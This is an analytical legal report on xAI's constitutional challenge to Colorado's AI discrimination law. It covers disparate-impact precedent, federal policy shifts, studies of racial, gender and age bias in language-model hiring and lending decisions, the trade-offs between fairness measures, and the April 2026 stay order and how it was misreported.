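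Kennedy also set limits, partly to avoid the constitutional problem Scalia had raised. A plaintiff has to identify a policy that causes the disparity, and that policy breaks the law only if it creates "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", according to the summary in Justia's *U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. Remedies should be race-neutral where possible, and court orders that impose racial targets or quotas might raise constitutional questions. But Kennedy added that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an attempt to solve a problem.

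By this standard, removing an irrelevant ZIP code is close to an ideal remedy, because it eliminates an arbitrary barrier and leaves the same rule for everyone. Separate cut-offs are the kind of remedy Kennedy warned against.

A Harvard Law Review comment on the case, *Texas Department of Housing & Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.*, welcomes Kennedy's approach as a way to reduce the importance of race without ignoring its effects, but it also points out a weakness in the distinction. Even a neutral measure can violate the Constitution if the government adopts it with discriminatory intent and it affects races differently. Any measure that successfully promotes racial equality will affect races differently, so a neutral measure could still be unconstitutional if wanting to narrow a racial gap counts as discriminatory intent.

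*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which xAI quotes repeatedly, did not settle this question. The Court struck down admissions programs in which an applicant's race could itself count in her favor. Places were limited, so an advantage for some applicants was a disadvantage for others. That reasoning applies directly to separate cut-offs, but it does not require a college or company to keep an irrelevant criterion because dropping it would change the racial mix. In 2024, the Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school that had dropped its entrance exam, partly in the hope of becoming more diverse. The share of places going to Asian American students had fallen from 73 to 54 percent after the change. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and two justices wanted to take this one.

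xAI also relies on *Croson*, the decision against Richmond's set-aside for minority contractors. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion there recommended race-neutral alternatives, such as simpler bidding procedures and training for small businesses of all races. Her suggestions look much more like removing a ZIP code than like a quota.

Under current precedent, Colorado has the stronger argument here. The department hopes the Court will go further. Kennedy, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer, who were all in the majority in *Inclusive Communities*, have since left the Court.

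### How much "unlawful" limits the duty

Colorado's answer to the claim that its law forces companies to discriminate depends heavily on the word "unlawful". If that word limited the duty to preventing discrimination that other laws already prohibited, a company could keep a job-related test with unequal results, as New Haven could have done. Requiring companies to take reasonable care not to break existing discrimination law hardly forces them to discriminate, unless the existing law does too.

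In the phrase "an unlawful differential treatment or impact", "differential" has to apply to both nouns, because otherwise the law would cover harm that fell on everyone equally. It would be odd if "unlawful" did not also apply to both. The department's argument would be stronger if "unlawful" applied only to "treatment", because any "impact" on a protected group would then count, but that reading is strained.

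Still, the law is open to argument because it lists traits such as limited English proficiency and veteran status, and services such as legal advice, for which existing law may provide no disparate-impact claim. A court could conclude that the legislature meant the new law to have some effect in those areas. Polis read the law as regulating results regardless of intent. Proposals to amend the law would have expressly tied the definition to existing discrimination statutes, which suggests that some negotiators doubted the word "unlawful" was enough to do so.

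The word also makes the law depend on what other laws prohibit. If the Supreme Court had narrowed disparate impact under Title VII, Colorado's definition of unlawful impact in hiring would have narrowed too, except where a state statute went further. A judge worried about Scalia's objection could therefore have limited Colorado's duty without striking it down.

### Pressure without a quota

The department can argue that companies respond to risk as well as to legal definitions. A developer facing penalties might adjust its tool until every group's ratio was safely above 0.80 rather than wait for a court to decide which gaps were lawful. Kennedy acknowledged this danger in *Ricci*, quoting an earlier warning that a focus on statistics can push employers into "inappropriate prophylactic measures".

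Courts have treated such pressure as a constitutional problem before. In *Lutheran Church-Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed rules under which the Federal Communications Commission compared the minority share of a radio station's employees with the minority share of the local workforce. The rules did not require stations to hire anyone, but the court applied strict scrutiny and struck them down because they gave stations that wanted to keep their licenses good reason to hire by race. The decision does not bind judges in Colorado, but it supports the department's basic idea.

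Colorado, by contrast, let a developer earn the presumption of reasonable care by meeting the disclosure rules, whatever its final ratio, so a nervous company had an alternative to changing its scores. Weiser could still have rebutted the presumption, and an investigator would surely have looked at pass rates. But a company that used separate cut-offs to avoid a penalty from Colorado would have exposed itself to both a Title VII suit and a Colorado penalty.

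The department's claim would be much stronger against a specific enforcement action. If Weiser had pursued a company solely because its ratio was 0.75, or had issued a rule demanding equal pass rates, the company could have cited actual pressure to balance its results by race. He did neither before Colorado replaced the law. The department is asking a court to assume that companies would have responded to a duty of care by adopting illegal preferences, even though lawful remedies were often available.

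### Whether widening a pool is discrimination

The authorization claim depends on what the exemption allowed. In Count VI, xAI quotes the full text, including the words about expanding "an applicant, customer, or participant pool", but its argument ignores those words. Two paragraphs later, xAI describes a developer that could "build an AI with the sole purpose of increasing diversity" and escape liability.

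The exemption applied only to a particular offer, license or use with the required "sole purpose," so xAI could not have retrained Grok to favor some races and then claimed a general exemption. A retailer might have qualified when it used Grok to search for new applicants, but not when it used Grok to score résumés. A hospital's use of Grok for treatment decisions would not have qualified either. The exemption also would not have covered a tool that marked down white applicants' scores, because lowering scores does not expand the applicant pool.

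Recruiting more widely is usually legal. In *Ricci*, Kennedy said the Court did not question "affirmative efforts to ensure that all groups have a fair opportunity to apply" for promotion. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected a white man's claim that an employer had discriminated by trying to recruit women and minorities. The court reasoned that a larger applicant pool does not keep anyone from competing.

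But some ways of expanding a pool do sort people by race. If an AI system showed the retailer's job advertisement only to members of group B, the pool might grow, but people in group A would never hear about the job. In *MD/DC/DE Broadcasters v. FCC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down recruiting rules for roughly this reason. The court reasoned that broadcasters have limited time and money for recruiting, so pressure to spend them on minorities would leave some other people uninformed about job openings because of their race.

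The words "customer" and "participant" create a bigger problem for Colorado. Job applicants have not yet received anything, but a bank's customers include the people it has agreed to lend to, and a training program's participants are the people it has admitted. A bank that approved members of one race at lower credit scores could say it was expanding its customer pool. The legislature probably had outreach in mind, but it did not say so, and its wording is the best textual support for the department's reading.

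Colorado would also have trouble explaining why it needed the exemption. If the definition covered only unlawful conduct, lawful recruiting was never covered, so the exemption either did nothing or excused something illegal. Kennedy reasoned similarly in *Inclusive Communities* when he inferred from the Fair Housing Act's exemptions that the act must otherwise cover disparate impact. Justice Samuel Alito answered in dissent that the exemptions were only safe harbors, which cautious legislators add to remove doubt. Colorado would have to borrow Alito's argument, although he concluded that the housing act did not cover disparate impact at all.

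Such exemptions drew suspicion before the lawsuit. A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy criticized a draft federal privacy bill, APRA, that allowed otherwise prohibited discrimination in collecting data for self-testing or for expanding a pool of applicants or customers. The contributor feared that the drafters hoped to "sneak algorithmic quotas into most algorithms" without having to defend them. The similarity between the bill's exemptions and Colorado's suggests that the state was using a common formula, but it does not show that the formula is harmless.

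### Permission and responsibility

Even under the broadest reading of the exemption, a company that discriminated would still have been subject to every other discrimination law. The bank with two credit standards would have avoided one new state duty, but federal lending law would still have applied to it.

"Authorizes" is therefore a strong word for what Colorado did. The Constitution restricts governments, not private companies, and a state is not normally responsible for conduct just because a statute doesn't cover it. In *Crawford v. Board of Education* (1982), the Supreme Court observed that simply repealing an anti-discrimination law had never counted as a racial classification. The department's best answer is *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), in which the Court struck down an amendment to California's constitution that let owners refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose. The Court thought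 the amendment would encourage private discrimination. But California's voters had removed existing protection and made it almost impossible for legislators to restore it, while Colorado created a new duty and left a gap in it.

The exemption favored one motive over others, and this is the strongest part of Count VI. A company was exempt if it expanded its applicant pool to increase diversity, but not if it did so to save money. "Diversity" could include men in nursing or white students at a mostly Black college, so the wording does not openly prefer any race. "Redress historical discrimination" comes closer to a racial preference, because a company would first have to decide which groups had faced discrimination in the past.

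If a court applied strict scrutiny to the exemption, Colorado would probably lose. The state would need to identify specific discrimination and show a "strong basis in evidence" that it had to act. xAI takes this rule from *Concrete Works v. Denver* (2003). Denver won that case after gathering years of evidence on how its construction industry treated minority firms, but Colorado's legislature gathered nothing comparable. The exemption also covered every protected trait and every kind of service, and it had no end date. In *Croson*, the Court asked why a plan meant to make up for discrimination against Black contractors in Richmond should also benefit an Aleut who had just moved there. xAI asks the same question about an Aleut who has just moved to Boulder.

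xAI's other criticisms are weaker. It calls the law too narrow because it does not protect the economically disadvantaged, but a state may prohibit racial discrimination without also prohibiting discrimination against the poor. It also cites Polis's complaint about intent, but that concerned the duty of care, whereas the exemption depends entirely on a company's purpose.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

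The department's theory is part of a wider change in federal policy. In an executive order signed on April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and told the attorney general to consider whether state laws imposing such liability had constitutional defects. That December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

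The department went further on June 9, 2026, six weeks after joining the Colorado case. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) hiring guidelines unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office objected that the guidelines allowed employers to be held liable solely for the effects of their hiring practices and pressured them to make decisions based on race. It drew on a June 2 Supreme Court order in a dispute over Alabama's electoral map, where the justices faulted a lower court for not considering whether legislators had acted in good faith.

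The office would still apply disparate impact to practices that show "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". An employer would only have to show that a practice was rational and useful for a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that a less harmful alternative would work just as well. The original hiring tool might fail even this test, because a ZIP code unrelated to the job serves no business purpose.

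That concession creates a problem for the claim that Colorado's law compels companies to discriminate. If the department accepts that disparate-impact liability can be constitutional when courts read it narrowly, it has to explain why a judge could not read Colorado's "unlawful" impact just as narrowly. If instead the Constitution forbids any duty to avoid disparate impact, the disparate-impact provision Congress added to Title VII in 1991 is invalid too.

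Other agencies followed. In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory when they disproportionately harm one group unintentionally, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

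In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These guidelines appear to contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reports that on October 29 the commission also revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records.

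These steps change what federal agencies investigate, but the statutes, including the 1991 provision, remain in force, and agencies cannot overrule *Griggs* or *Inclusive Communities*. An applicant from group B could still sue the Denver retailer over the ZIP codes if she found out that the tool had used them.

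## Do AI systems discriminate in such decisions, and does correcting them distort the results?

The case against the 2024 law depends partly on two factual claims. xAI tells the court that Colorado acted on "speculative concerns" about discrimination by AI. It also predicts that compliance would deprive Grok's users of "statistically accurate explanations". President Trump similarly warned in his December 2025 order that the law might "force AI models to produce false results". Researchers have tested both claims, though rarely on the tools that employers and lenders buy.

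xAI supplies some of the evidence itself. To argue that the public already has the information Colorado wanted, it cites four studies of how language models make decisions about people. All four found differences by race, sex or age, and two of them came out before the legislature passed the law in May 2024. xAI can still fault the legislature for citing no evidence, but some existed.

The studies use two kinds of test. In a name-swap test, researchers give a model applications that differ only in the name, or in a line stating the person's race or sex. If the answers differ, the model is treating people differently because of that trait. In an outcome test, researchers run a tool on real applicants and compare the groups' pass rates, as the four-fifths rule does. This can reveal a disparate impact but not its cause, because real applicants also differ in experience and in the jobs they apply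 for.

### The four studies in xAI's complaint

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage, a rental application or a job offer. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 questions. Claude 2 was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people of color than for white men, and less likely to answer yes for people over 60. When only a name signaled race, the advantage for people of color shrank, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant.

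xAI quotes the finding about race and gender but leaves out the one about age, which appears in the same sentence of the study. Age was a protected trait under Colorado's law. Claude 2 is long out of date, so these results say little about current models.

An, Huang and colleagues (*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, 2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the work histories, education and skills from real-world data and assigned the names at random. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80 out of 100, about 35 percent of applicants would get a job. A Black woman's chance of being hired was 1.7 percentage points higher than a similar white man's, a white woman's was 1.4 points higher, and a Black man's was 1.4 points lower. A test that compared only Black and white applicants would have mostly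 missed these differences, because the higher scores of Black women offset the lower scores of Black men.

These gaps are small enough that Black men would get jobs at roughly 96 percent of white men's rate, well above the four-fifths line. But among 100,000 Black men, a gap of 1.4 percentage points would mean 1,400 fewer hires. The invented résumés were simpler than real ones, and GPT-3.5 is another old model. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, the published version by An, Huang and colleagues, covers several models, including GPT-4o.

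The most recent of the four, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), comes from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado had 20 models, including Grok 3, choose between two people described in invented documents. Each pair of documents appeared twice, the second time with the genders swapped. When the outcome was desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or an apartment, the models picked the woman in 56.4 percent of nearly 24,000 decisions. When it was bad, such as a layoff or an eviction, they picked the man 51.3 percent of the time. Differences by ethnicity were tiny. White candidates were picked very slightly less often for desirable outcomes, and that gap disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating ethnicity.

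The order in which candidates appeared mattered about as much as their gender. The models chose the first candidate 57.2 percent of the time, which is hard to defend in a hiring tool even though it is unrelated to any protected trait. But the experiment made the models choose between two people, and Rozado notes earlier research in which models came closer to parity when they rated résumés one at a time. A tool that scores each applicant separately, like the Denver retailer's, might therefore show a smaller preference for women.

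Only one of the four studies used real applicants. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues ran nine general-purpose language models on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs, after removing names and other personal details. They counted a candidate as selected if the score reached the model's median, and divided the lowest selection rate among racial groups by the highest. The ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and only DeepSeek R1 met the four-fifths (0.80) threshold.

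GPT-4o selected 77 percent of Asian candidates, 69 percent of white candidates, 66 percent of Black candidates and 59 percent of Native American candidates, a pattern that a simple bias in favor of white applicants would not explain. Because the models never saw a name, the gaps must come from the contents of the résumés or from which jobs people applied for. Some of the gaps may reflect real differences in how well candidates fit those jobs.

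Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report that the company's model did far better, with a ratio of 0.96. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the comparison, but the gaps in the other models are large enough to take seriously.

The four public studies cannot replace tests of the version of Grok that a company buys. Rozado recommends much of what Colorado required, including regular audits of group outcomes, documentation of how a system reaches decisions, and a way for people to appeal. An article in City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, goes further, arguing that nobody should trust AI to make high-stakes decisions on its own until it is clear that these systems are fair.

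### What newer models do

The bias that language models show in hiring tests has changed direction in newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models with a method that economists developed for testing large employers, using more than 24,000 paired job postings for each model. An OpenAI model from 2023 favored white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favored Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no measurable gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onward either favored women or showed no gap.

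This is the best evidence for xAI that the problem may be shrinking, at least for race in OpenAI's models. But the GPT-3.5 result conflicts with that of An and colleagues, who found that the model favored women. The studies' different résumés and instructions may explain the conflict. If so, a developer cannot test a model once and assume the result holds for every employer.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names that signaled race and gender to résumés with no name. The differences in score varied with the platform, the type of résumé and the combination of race and gender. In one exploratory test, a version of Google's Gemini marked down only Black men. Some of the measured effects look enormous, partly because the study's statistical scale makes even a moderate difference look large when a model gives nearly the same score every time.

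The wording of a job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. When a posting stressed traits such as ambition and independence, the models gave women lower recommendation scores, an effect of about 0.3 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. Wording about cooperation partly reversed this. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates much more, by 0.65 to 0.76 on the same scale. The main cause was an explicit label of the candidate's demographic group, so an employer that kept such labels out of its prompts could probably avoid much of the problem.

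In lending, the evidence points to discrimination against Black applicants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) used data from real mortgage applications and changed only the signals of the borrower's race. Several generations of models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and the gaps were larger for riskier loans. These were recommendations in an experiment, and a bank might use a different kind of model or have a person check the result, but the findings make it hard to call the risk speculative.

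### Preferences for women and minority applicants

Several of these studies found models favoring people whom employers have historically excluded. In *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, Kearns describes another audit, by the Wharton School, in which models rated women and people of color above white men. That complicates the argument of the law's supporters, who feared mainly that algorithms would perpetuate old prejudices.

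It also gives some support to the challengers' fear of overcorrection. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that Claude 2 might have overgeneralized from training examples meant to counter racism and sexism. They also suggested that the people who rated its answers might have had different preferences from the typical American voter. They offered both as speculation, and neither involved a state law. Developers produced these models before Colorado's law was due to take effect, so its enforcement could not have caused the models' preferences.

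But a preference for women is also evidence that Colorado had a problem to address. A hiring model that gives a woman a better chance than an equally qualified man discriminates against him, and the law's definition covered men as well as women. A developer that tested its product, as Colorado expected, could have found the preference and removed it. xAI therefore cannot use these findings to show that AI companies have gone too far and also claim that nobody has shown any discrimination.

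### A claim under existing law

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, was not brought under Colorado's law. Workday supplies software that employers use to sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

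That ruling supports xAI's argument that older laws already deal with biased AI, since it suggests that federal employment law can apply to a developer as well as an employer. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. She has not decided whether the company's software discriminates.

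The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people with age claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have done so. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that the case concerns three different features, built by two companies, that each customer switches on and configures for itself. The class-action hearing is scheduled for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

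Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. Applicants could respond to this more easily if employers had given them the kind of notice that Colorado's law required.

### Ways to reduce bias

xAI tells the court that every method of reducing bias requires a developer to alter its training data, the model's internal architecture or its fine-tuning. One of its own examples is a change to the system prompt, which alters none of these.

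Some methods change the training data. A developer can take a sentence such as "he worked as an engineer" and add a copy that says "she", so that the model sees both equally often. Other methods change how the model learns, for example by rewarding unbiased answers. Still others suppress the parts of the model's network that contribute most to biased answers. These methods are the most likely to affect answers outside hiring or lending, and that effect is xAI's main worry in its free speech claims.

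An employer or developer can also change the model's input instead of the model itself. The simplest approach is to remove names from résumés, but it does not always work. When Rozado removed the line stating gender but left the names, the models' preference for women fell only from 56.4 to 54.1 percent. Anzenberg and colleagues removed the names too and still found large racial gaps, because other parts of a résumé can differ between groups.

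Finally, a company can change how it uses a score, for example by lowering the cut-off for everyone or interviewing more people just below it. Separate cut-offs by race are the most direct way to equalize results, but federal law forbids them in hiring.

### What the corrections cost

How correcting a bias affects accuracy depends on where the bias comes from. Suppose a model gives the same résumé 75 points under one name and 70 under another that suggests a different race. At least one of those scores must be wrong as an assessment of the work history, and the employer can remove the difference without ignoring a relevant qualification. The name might still help predict something missing from the résumé, but an employer may not use race to predict it.

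Tamkin and colleagues tried several instructions of this kind on Claude 2. Telling the model that the law forbade it to consider protected traits, or asking it to decide as if it had never seen them, lowered the average discrimination score to about 0.15. At that score, a model that would otherwise say yes to half of all applicants would say yes to about 54 percent of the favored group. The new answers correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so the instructions had not made the model answer at random or say yes to everyone.

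xAI cites this study as evidence of "difficult accuracy trade-offs" in correcting biased training data. The study does not show that. Tamkin and colleagues changed the prompts and left the training data alone. Their questions also had no correct answers, so they could not measure accuracy at all. They measured how far the decisions moved, and some movement was the purpose of the exercise.

The mortgage experiment comes closer to a real test. Bowen and colleagues found that simple changes to the prompt reduced the racial gaps with little downside. When the models had no information about race, their recommendations closely tracked real lenders' decisions, so a lender could apparently get useful advice without telling the model an applicant's race. But agreement with lenders is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because lenders make mistakes and may be biased.

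Eightfold's model had the smallest racial gaps and was also the most accurate. Given one candidate who had succeeded and one who had not, it would rank the successful one higher about 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best general-purpose models. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that employers need not choose between accuracy and fairness.

That conclusion goes too far, because Eightfold compared a specialized model with general-purpose ones and did not correct a single model and measure the change. "Success" in its data meant an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, so a model that predicts success well may also reproduce employers' mistakes. And if recruiters had seen Eightfold's score before they chose, the comparison would favor its model. The study shows that a more accurate tool can also produce smaller gaps, but not that every correction can be made without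 reducing accuracy.

Accuracy can fall when a company forces groups with different underlying rates to have the same results. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues showed this with bail data from Broward County, Florida, in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017). They compared a rule that detained the defendants with the highest estimated risk of violent crime with one that detained the same share of each racial group. The second rule required a different cut-off for each race, and they estimated that it would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9 percent. Bail differs from hiring, however, and the data on who commits crimes have their own biases.

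### Why fairness measures conflict

The bail result follows from arithmetic that applies to any imperfect prediction. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 60 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would, perhaps because group B has lower incomes. In both groups, the lender's model approves 80 percent of the people who would repay and 20 percent of those who would not.

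The lender therefore approves 56 people from group A, of whom 48 repay, and 38 people from group B, of whom 24 repay. The model is fair by one reasonable standard, because a creditworthy person has the same chance of approval in either group. But group B's approval rate is only 0.68 times group A's, below the four-fifths line, and an approved borrower from group B is much less likely to repay than one from group A.

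The lender could change the cut-off for group B to fix either of these differences. The table shows one plausible result of each change.

| Group and rule | Approved (of 100) | Approved borrowers who repay | Good borrowers refused | Bad borrowers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 56 | 86% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 38 | 63% | 20% | 20% |
| Group B, same repayment rate as A | 21 | 86% | 40% | 4% |
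| Group B, same approval rate as A | 56 | 48% | 10% | 41% |

If the lender raises group B's cut-off until its approved borrowers are as reliable as group A's, it rejects 40 percent of the group B applicants who would have repaid. If it instead lowers the cut-off until the approval rates match, more than half of group B's approved borrowers default, and correct decisions about group B fall from 80 in 100 to 68.

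No choice of cut-off can avoid the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of these good borrowers whom the model approves, and *f* the share of bad borrowers whom it approves. The share of approved borrowers who repay is then *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, this share must differ too, unless the model never approves a bad borrower. Rozado likewise notes that, in general, only perfect prediction would remove the conflict.

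When the lender in the example moves a cut-off, its decisions change but the model's estimate of each person's risk does not. The new decisions may cost money or treat someone unfairly, but they do not make the estimates false. The phrase "false results" fits better if a developer retrains the model to report that two people carry the same risk when good evidence shows that they do not. Colorado's law did not call for that, and it did not say which of the four columns in the table a company should try to equalize.

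## What did the court order on April 27, 2026?

On April 27, three days after the Justice Department joined the case, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a request from all three parties to put the case on hold and stop Weiser from enforcing the law in the meantime. Chung did not decide whether the law is constitutional, though some law firms and news outlets described the result as a restraining order, an injunction or a judge blocking the law. The court has not yet considered any of the evidence described above.

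### Two motions in one day

xAI and Weiser filed the first request on Friday, April 24. It was a joint motion to cancel the scheduling conference, suspend the deadlines and pause enforcement. By then Domenico had already let the United States into the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The first motion came only from xAI and Weiser, which is probably why the Justice Department filed a revised version later that day for all three parties. Domenico referred the first motion to Chung on Friday and the second on Monday, and Chung granted the second that same Monday.

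According to the motion, the legislature might replace the law before its session ended in mid-May, so Weiser did not intend to write rules until then, as StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. He also did not intend to enforce the 2024 law or any replacement until he had finished the rules. Nobody had introduced a replacement bill yet, but Representative Titone predicted that one would pass before June 30, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

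Weiser's stated intention would have given xAI little security without a court order. He could have changed his mind, and his term ends in January 2027. An order against him as attorney general also binds his successor, and either could be held in contempt for disobeying it.

### The four clauses

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) has four numbered clauses. Under the first, Weiser may not "initiate enforcement" or open an investigation for any alleged violation on or before the 14th day after the court rules on xAI's "forthcoming motion for a preliminary injunction".

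Weiser cannot enforce the law against violations that happen during the protected period, even after that period ends, unless the court changes its order. *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Proskauer, says the order prohibits enforcement "until" 14 days after the ruling, which could lead employers to think that Weiser might then pursue older violations.

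The first clause also covers "any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205 enacted during this legislative session". Without those words, xAI would have had no protection under a new law. The clause seems to cover SB 26-189, because both chambers had passed it by the session's scheduled end and it is the kind of bill the parties were expecting. Polis signed it the next day, May 14, so a very literal reader could argue that it was not enacted during the session. Lawyers at the firm Buchalter, writing in Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), treat the new law as covered.

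The order did not suspend the 2024 law. If the legislature had done nothing, the law would have taken effect on June 30, and companies would have had to meet all of its requirements, even though the only official who could enforce them had to wait to do so. The order also did not affect other laws, including the older discrimination statutes.

The second clause requires xAI to file its motion for a preliminary injunction, and amend its complaint if necessary, "within 28 days after final adoption of rulemaking" under the 2024 law or any replacement. This lets xAI see the final law and rules before deciding what to challenge.

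The third clause cancels the June 16 scheduling conference and suspends the other deadlines until the court rules on xAI's motion. This puts the whole case on hold until the attorney general adopts his rules, because xAI does not have to file its motion before then. He cannot start enforcement until the court has ruled on that motion and the 14 days have passed.

The order sets no date for the rules or the ruling. The 2024 law did not require Weiser to write rules, so the pause could have lasted indefinitely. The 2026 law requires them by January 1, 2027. The order also does not specify what happens if xAI misses its deadline, though Weiser would presumably have to ask the court to lift the pause.

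In the fourth clause, Chung denied the first joint motion as moot. The denial did not disadvantage xAI or Weiser, because Chung had just granted the revised version.

### An example of the timetable

Suppose the attorney general adopts final rules on December 15, 2026, and the court rules on xAI's motion on May 1, 2027. Both dates are invented, but the 2026 law does take effect on January 1.

| Date | Event |
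|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | The attorney general adopts the rules |
| January 1, 2027 | The 2026 law takes effect |
| January 12, 2027 | Last day for xAI to file its motion |
| May 1, 2027 | The court rules on the motion |
| May 15, 2027 | Last day on which a violation is beyond enforcement |

Suppose also that the order protects the Denver retailer as well as xAI, which is debatable. The attorney general then cannot pursue the retailer, even in June, for failing to give a required notice on March 3, but he can pursue it for failing to give one on May 20.

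Some violations would be harder to date. The 2026 law gives an employer 30 days to explain certain rejections. If the retailer rejects an applicant on April 20 and never explains why, the violation arguably happens only when the deadline passes on May 20, too late for the order to cover it.

Colorado cannot enforce the law against violations through May 15, whether xAI wins or loses on May 1. If xAI wins, the new injunction would protect the company from then on. But xAI has asked for an order protecting only itself, so Colorado could still enforce the law against other companies for violations from May 16 onward, even though a judge had just found it probably unconstitutional. Those companies would need the Justice Department to win a broader order, or would have to file their own lawsuits.

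### Chung's reasons

Chung found "good cause" for the pause and applied the test that Colorado's federal judges use to decide whether to put a case on hold. Under that test, from *String Cheese Incident v. Stylus Shows* (2006), judges consider the plaintiff's interest in moving quickly, the burden on the defendant, the court's convenience, the interests of people outside the case, and the public interest.

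Chung wrote that a pause would not harm the plaintiff, who did not oppose it, and that it would save the parties the cost of litigating. He also found that it would be efficient for the court, would not hurt anyone outside the case and would be in the public interest. None of these factors concerns who is likely to win, and he addressed each in a few words, as judges often do when nobody objects.

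The finding about people outside the case is the most questionable. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology told StateScoop that the delay left Coloradans without protection from "real and documented harms" in decisions about their lives. The order did not remove any protection in April, because the law was still two months from taking effect. But if the legislature had not replaced the law, a job applicant would have had rights after June 30 that the attorney general could not enforce. No party represented applicants, and all three parties wanted the pause.

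A preliminary injunction, by contrast, would depend partly on whether xAI was likely to win, and xAI had not yet filed a motion for one. Chung also could not have granted one on his own, because under federal law a magistrate judge can only recommend a decision on an injunction unless every party agrees to let him decide the case, and not every party had agreed.

### Errors in reporting the order

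Chung's order could easily last more than a year, and nobody had to show any harm to get it. *Colorado’s Impending AI Law Thrown Into More Doubt By Court Ruling* (2026), an article by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, states that the court "granted a temporary restraining order". But a temporary restraining order is an emergency measure that normally lasts days or weeks, and whoever requests it must show that serious harm will come before the court can hold a full hearing. The article correctly states that the court did not weigh the arguments.

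xAI asked for a real temporary restraining order that July, in its Minnesota lawsuit over "nudification" tools. The judge refused because xAI had waited until three days before the state's ban took effect, according to AI Challenge Watch. That was a contested request that xAI lost, whereas in Colorado nobody contested the request.

Proskauer calls the Colorado order an "injunction", which suggests that xAI had persuaded a judge. The word is understandable, because the order's first clause commands a state official not to enforce a law, and disobeying it could have much the same consequences as disobeying an injunction. NTD's headline, *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026), gives a similar impression because it leaves out Weiser's agreement. MLex's headline, *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026), is better because it includes both the attorney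 general's agreement and the judge's approval.

Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, makes a more serious mistake. It reports that the court cited the law's potential "undue burden on interstate commerce" and its conflict with federal AI policy, but Chung's order contains neither reason. The website cautions that it had not checked court records. It credits Fisher Phillips, but the firm's article on the order attributes the commerce argument to xAI.

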